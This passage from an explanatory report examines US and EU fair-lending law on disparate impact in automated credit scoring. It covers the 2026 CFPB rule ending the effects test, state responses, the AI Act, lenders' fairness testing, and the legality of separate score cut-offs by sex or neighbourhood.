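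Knowing about a gap and leaving it alone is probably not enough to prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about public jobs, the US Supreme Court held that intent means choosing a policy because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it.

A disparate-impact claim doesn't require discriminatory intent. It has three steps. First, the claimant shows that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. The lender can then defend the practice as serving a legitimate business need. If the lender succeeds, the claimant can still win if a less discriminatory practice would have met that need as well.

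The first step usually compares approval rates, so a threshold gap is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass it. The hypothetical lender that required an 80% chance of repayment from everyone approved 80% of group A and 60% of group B. Group B could probably pass the first step even though it faced the same standard. Conversely, a lender might approve 60% of both women and men although the women it barely approves repay 90% of the time and the men it barely approves repay 83% of the time. The women are better risks overall but are not approved more often, and because the approval rates are equal, they may be unable to show a court any disparity.

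Threshold estimates are more useful for finding the cause of a disparity. In housing cases, the Supreme Court requires claimants to identify a specific policy that caused it. If the threshold gap disappears when the auditor removes one input from the model, the claimant can identify the use of that input as a possible cause.

At the second step, a lender will normally argue that the applicants it refused were less creditworthy. Equal effective thresholds support this defence. If women just above a cut-off of 0.80 repay 84% of the time and men 79%, the gap weakens the defence, because the lender is probably refusing women just below the cut-off who are better risks than some of the men it approves. The lender can still argue that its score predicts repayment well overall, or that defaults cost it different amounts in the two groups, and a court might accept either argument.

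A gap also suggests that a less discriminatory alternative may exist. Suppose the lender replaced 100 of those men with 100 of the refused women, and these women also repaid 84% of the time. Five more loans would be repaid. If a repaid loan earns £100 and a default loses £700, the lender would gain £4,000. But the claimant needs a rule that identifies these women without using their sex, for instance by distinguishing parental leave from unemployment. Even when outcomes for refused applicants are missing, the test by Liu, Molinari and Velez can sometimes show that a fairer and more accurate rule exists.

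### The federal dispute

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, recognised disparate impact from 1977 under the name "effects test". The CFPB removed the test in a rule that it issued on 22 April 2026 and that took effect on 21 July. Under the new text, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group.

The bureau argues mainly from the wording of the statute. ECOA makes it unlawful to discriminate "on the basis of" sex, age and other grounds. As the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) explains, the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under employment and housing statutes that also refer to the effects of an action, with phrases like "otherwise adversely affect". ECOA has no such phrase. The 1977 rule relied instead on congressional reports, which the bureau considers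 too weak a basis. The bureau also worries that lenders who fear liability will consider sex or race when designing their policies, or avoid policies that could expand access to credit.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics pointed out that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact, three years before Congress passed ECOA. According to a 1976 Senate report, courts could look at the effects of a creditor's practices. ECOA also requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The bureau replies that this provision could refer to degrees of intent.

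The critics' best precedent is *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 case under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that law's section on property loans, even though the section's ban on discrimination is worded much like ECOA's and doesn't mention effects. The bureau answers that the same section exempts property appraisers in a way that would be pointless without disparate-impact liability, and that ECOA has nothing similar. Both readings seem defensible. Critics also argued that intent is very hard to prove when a model sets the weights on its inputs, a practical point that matters more for automated lending.

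Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so they will ultimately decide whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does and two more have assumed it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. A borrower can therefore still bring such a claim and ask the court to reject the bureau's interpretation. However, ECOA protects a creditor that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, and lenders would probably invoke this protection.

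Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule, and both appear to be pending. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026. Its complaint alleges that the rule contradicts the statute, that the bureau didn't properly answer comments or weigh costs, and that the bureau's acting director lacked authority, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the rule. On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed what Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts as the second case. NCLC's lawyers helped bring that suit in a Massachusetts federal court. According to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), it challenges the end of the effects test and two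 other changes, one of which affects separate thresholds.

The Federal Trade Commission also ended its enforcement of disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). The housing department proposed in January to repeal its disparate-impact regulation.

The Fair Housing Act has not changed, as LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) stresses even though it reads the bureau's rule favourably. Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Act over mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The Act protects sex but not age, so if a neutral mortgage model holds women to a stricter standard, a woman can bring a claim, but an older applicant can't bring one for the same treatment based on age.

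### State law

For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, state law is now the safest basis for a disparate-impact claim. In September 2026 the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including New York and California, published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that neither the President nor a federal agency can rewrite federal or state statutes, and that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable. The guidance covers lending, according to NFHA (2026), but it creates no new obligations. A lender's liability still depends on each state's statute and courts.

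New Jersey, which isn't among the 14, adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025. On 3 September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it. As Romero reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026), the association objects that a claimant can rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't have to show that a disparity is large or statistically meaningful. In home lending, the lender must also prove that no less discriminatory method would have achieved its goal, a burden the association says federal law puts on the claimant. No judge had ruled when the suit was reported.

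If the association describes the rule correctly, the same audit could have different consequences in different courts. If an auditor finds a five-point gap but can't produce a better model, the claim may fail where the claimant has the burden at the third step. In New Jersey, the lender would have to show that it had looked for a better model and that none existed.

The main routes for a disparate-impact claim in the United States are now these:

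| Gap by | Personal loan | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | State law; ECOA if a court rejects the bureau's reading | The same, and the Fair Housing Act |
| Age | State law where it protects age; ECOA if a court rejects the bureau's reading | The same |
| Employment type | Only if it causes a gap between protected groups | Only if it causes a gap between protected groups |

### Age and part-time income

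Under Regulation B, a lender may use age in a scoring system only if it builds the system from data on creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, validates it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidates it periodically. Suppose applicants over 62 who score just above the cut-off repay 92% of the time and younger ones 85%. The gap doesn't make the system unlawful, but a lender that never checked for it will find it harder to show that its validation was adequate.

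ECOA allows a lender to consider an elderly applicant's age in order to favour them, so the lender can lower its cut-off for applicants aged 62 or over without breaking this law. ECOA gives lenders no equivalent permission to favour women or the young.

The bureau also cites the age exception in the dispute over disparate impact. It argues that the exception permits open use of age, which would otherwise be disparate treatment, and therefore doesn't imply that Congress had unintentional effects in mind.

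Regulation B bans lenders from discounting income merely because it is part-time, which is its only specific rule about a feature of employment. Under the official commentary, the lender must judge the reliability of such income from the applicant's actual circumstances, not from statistics about a group. If an automated lender's model lowers part-time workers' scores because part-time workers default more often, it is applying a group statistic. The lender could more easily defend a model that uses the applicant's own record of monthly deposits.

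This rule doesn't depend on the effects test, so a part-time worker doesn't have to show that the practice harms women. A threshold gap between part-time and full-time workers is a reason to check how the model treats part-time income, though the gap alone isn't a violation. Self-employed and temporary workers have no comparable protection for their income.

### European law

European Union law calls its version of disparate impact indirect discrimination. Directive 2004/113/EC, which covers sex discrimination in goods and services, applies the term to a neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. As in American law, a threshold gap is relevant to both the disadvantage and the justification. Avoiding defaults is a legitimate aim, but a score that underrates women near the cut-off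 is a poor means of achieving it, especially if a better one is available.

Treating applicants differently by employment type can also be indirect discrimination. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), the Court of Justice held that a department store could be discriminating indirectly against women by excluding part-time workers from its pension scheme, if this affected far more women than men and the store couldn't justify it. Although that case concerned employment, a similar argument could apply to a lender that refuses part-time workers, and repayment data would then show whether the refusals had a basis in risk.

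The EU's general directive on age discrimination covers only employment. The 2023 consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, extends protection against age discrimination to credit. It permits different conditions when objective criteria justify them, so a lender can probably set loan prices for older applicants, or refuse them, based on sound evidence about risk. No court seems to have decided yet how good that evidence must be.

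The AI Act classifies AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, document how the system works and meet accuracy standards. As passed in 2024, the Act also requires lenders to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. It doesn't set a maximum gap between groups or require lenders to compare thresholds.

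These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The older bans on discrimination apply in the meantime. EU data protection law treats ethnicity as specially sensitive but not sex or age, so lenders can record sex and age more easily, which helps auditors in Europe.

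### How American lenders test their models

Many American lenders already test their models for disparities, but not usually by estimating thresholds. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors before the CFPB changed its rule. All participants who worked at lenders subject to the credit laws described a dedicated fair-lending unit. These units typically begin by reviewing a model's inputs, and some units sort them into green, yellow and red lists. Red inputs are forbidden, and yellow ones need more analysis.

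Models used for approvals or pricing are then tested for disparate impact. Common measures are the adverse impact ratio and the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. Neither measure uses repayment data. One lawyer's institution used something closer to a calibration check, comparing each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate. It considered the risk low if the model didn't worsen the existing disparity.

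Accurate averages can hide a threshold gap, however. Suppose half of a lender's female borrowers score 0.80, right at the cut-off, and 84% of them repay. The other half score 0.96, and 92% of them repay. The model's average prediction for women matches their 88% repayment rate, but it underestimates repayment at the cut-off by four percentage points.

When a test reveals a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory model. Most participants described drop-one analysis, in which the lender removes one input, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity shrinks. Several considered this method outdated for complex models, where many inputs together can carry the same information. A few firms instead train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

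Other firms accept no loss of performance. One participant described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a measure of accuracy because the original scored 0.50. The participant found this inconsistent, since firms may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. Business executives usually make the final choice, and they can keep the original model and accept the legal risk.

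Some obstacles come from the fear of disparate treatment. At many firms, the people who build models can't see data on race or sex, or even the results of the tests. A fair-lending team may tell them to change a model without saying what is wrong with it. One firm gave its modellers an automatic bias estimate but limited how often they could run it, because 150 attempts might in effect let them work out the demographic data.

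The finding most relevant to an audit by age or employment type is that lenders mostly tested for race and sex. One engineer said firms weren't very interested in other groups because regulators seemed satisfied. Participants also said examinations by regulators motivated them more than lawsuits did. If so, the end of federal enforcement could weaken testing even where state law still allows claims. An anonymous commenter on the CFPB's proposal argued instead that banks would keep their programmes because states and private parties could still sue. Black and colleagues found no small lenders or state regulators to interview, so their evidence on this point comes mostly from large, federally supervised institutions.

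### Two reasons for separate cut-offs

A lender could address a threshold gap by setting a separate score cut-off for each group. It might do this to hold both groups to the same repayment probability, or to approve the same share of each group's creditworthy applicants. These two aims can require different cut-offs, and their costs differ considerably.

Correcting a miscalibrated score serves the first aim. In the earlier example, with scores four points too low for women and one point too high for men, cut-offs of 0.76 for women and 0.81 for men correspond to an 80% chance of repayment. The lender approves more women and fewer men, and makes more accurate decisions. Adding sex to the model would have much the same effect, as in the "aware" model that Coots and colleagues tested.

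The second aim is to equalise true-positive rates. The lender picks a target $k$, such as 86%, and finds the cut-off $c_g$ for each group that satisfies

$$\Pr(S \ge c_g \mid Y = 1,\ G = g) = k.$$

Lowering a group's cut-off always raises this rate or leaves it unchanged, so the lender can adjust each group's cut-off until the rates match. The lender needs only the scores and an estimate of who would repay, and doesn't have to retrain or understand the model.

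If the groups differ in risk, equal true-positive rates require unequal thresholds. The hypothetical lender with an 80% threshold for everyone approved 86% of the people in group A who would repay, but only 69% (530 of 770) of those in group B. To reach 86% in B, it must approve another 131 people who would repay. The remaining applicants have a 60% chance of repaying, so it must make about 219 more loans, and 88 of those borrowers will default. The lender earns £100 per repaid loan and loses £700 per default, so it would lose about £48,000 on the extra loans. The share of B's borrowers who default would rise from 12% to 19%. The lender could also equalise the rates by refusing more creditworthy people in A, but that would not help anyone in B.

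### Separate cut-offs by neighbourhood income

*One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested the second kind of remedy. It compared people in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods, where the median income is less than 80% of the metropolitan area's median, with everyone else. It used American credit files from 2000 to 2021. A person counted as a good risk if they didn't fall 90 days behind on any account within two years.

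The team trained logistic regression models and more flexible XGBoost models on two years of data at a time. They tested each model on a later two-year period, leaving a gap between the periods so that no model was trained on outcomes a lender couldn't have known. With one cut-off for everybody, good risks in lower-income neighbourhoods were about six percentage points less likely to be classified as good risks than those elsewhere. The scores were also less accurate for the lower-income neighbourhoods.

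Lower cut-offs for those neighbourhoods greatly reduced the gap, but the models then classified more people who would default as good risks. This would hurt lenders' profits and leave some borrowers with debts they couldn't repay. The trade-off improved when the team introduced the separate cut-offs together with the better model. A lender upgrading its software could therefore use some of the gain in accuracy to offset the extra errors from a lower cut-off.

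The study counts default on any account, so it has an outcome for everyone in the sample and avoids the problem of missing labels. But the sample consisted of people with credit files, not applicants for a particular loan, and the files did not record income. The study doesn't measure what an actual lender would gain or lose. It also gives no estimate by sex, and there is little reason to expect the same six-point gap between women and men, whose average credit scores are much closer than those of rich and poor neighbourhoods.

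Even setting cut-offs by neighbourhood might be unlawful. Meursault and colleagues note that American lenders typically treat location as a close proxy for protected traits and keep it out of their decisions. They leave open whether federal, state or local law would permit their remedy.

### Why a cut-off by sex may be disparate treatment

With cut-offs of 0.76 for women and 0.81 for men, a man who scores 0.80 is refused and a woman with the same score gets a loan. The lender can show that he has a 79% chance of repaying and she has an 84% chance, but only from the average for each sex. The man would have got the loan if he were a woman, which is what disparate treatment ordinarily means.

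The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in employment in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), holding that an employer couldn't make women pay more into a pension fund than men, although women live longer on average. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by sex or race on employment tests. ECOA has no such clause, but its general ban on discrimination by sex probably has the same effect.

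The EU's highest court ruled similarly on insurance in *Test-Achats* (2011), striking down an exception that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums on the basis of accurate statistics. The 2004 directive does let member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to sex. That provision might cover a public programme of loans for women, but it would be a less secure basis for a private lender's permanent correction to its score.

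Under the old rules, American lenders could also approve women at a lower cut-off through a special purpose credit programme. ECOA exempts these programmes, which serve people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, and a company could restrict one to women. The 2026 CFPB rule that ended the effects test also forbids lenders to define these programmes by sex, race, colour or national origin. NCLC explains that the change applies to profit-making lenders, and that for other protected traits they must now show that each participant would have been refused credit because of that trait. Programmes run by non-profit organisations or authorised by law keep their exemption.

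### Should the law allow them?

Supporters of separate cut-offs argue that a lender applying a single cut-off to a miscalibrated score already holds women and men to different standards, and that the law prevents it from using an applicant's sex to correct this. Meursault and colleagues cite a growing literature finding that excluding protected traits is a poor way to reduce disparities. Some commenters on the CFPB's proposal added that credit differs from jobs or university places because a lender can approve one more applicant without turning another away. That is true of a lender that only lowers its cut-off for women, but not of one that also raises it for men.

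Opponents say that each applicant is entitled to a decision that doesn't depend on their group. The Mortgage Bankers Association argues that New Jersey's rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, and a policy group told the CFPB that the threat of liability forces lenders into unconstitutional racial balancing. Other commenters replied that the bureau hadn't given any examples of lenders doing this. The interviews partly support that reply, since the lenders they describe worked hard to keep protected traits out of their models and often accepted the disparities that remained.

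The case for separate cut-offs is strongest when they correct a proven error in the score, because the lender then makes fewer mistakes about both groups. But estimates of that error are often imprecise. In the earlier example with 2,000 loans to each sex, the estimated gap of five points had a standard error of 2.3, so its 95% interval ran from about 0.5 to 9.5 points. A lender that set its cut-offs five points apart on that evidence might correct the gap, hardly reduce it or create a new one against men. It would also have to keep adjusting the cut-offs as its applicants and model changed.

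Cut-offs that equalise true-positive rates are harder to defend when the groups differ in actual risk, because some of the people they are meant to help end up in default. When the gap in those rates comes from a noisy score, better information about the disadvantaged group can help without leading to those defaults, as Reich found in her simulations.

Many lenders prefer the compromise of using data on sex only to compare finished models, never to decide on an applicant. One engineer's legal department approved such a search because it kept the demographic data separate from the model. A woman and a man with the same inputs then get the same score, so the method avoids the most obvious form of disparate treatment. It can reduce a threshold gap only if some combination of permitted inputs captures what sex would have added. The method is also open to dispute, because a lender that picks a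 model for its effect on women has considered sex in designing its policy, which the CFPB says it wants to discourage.
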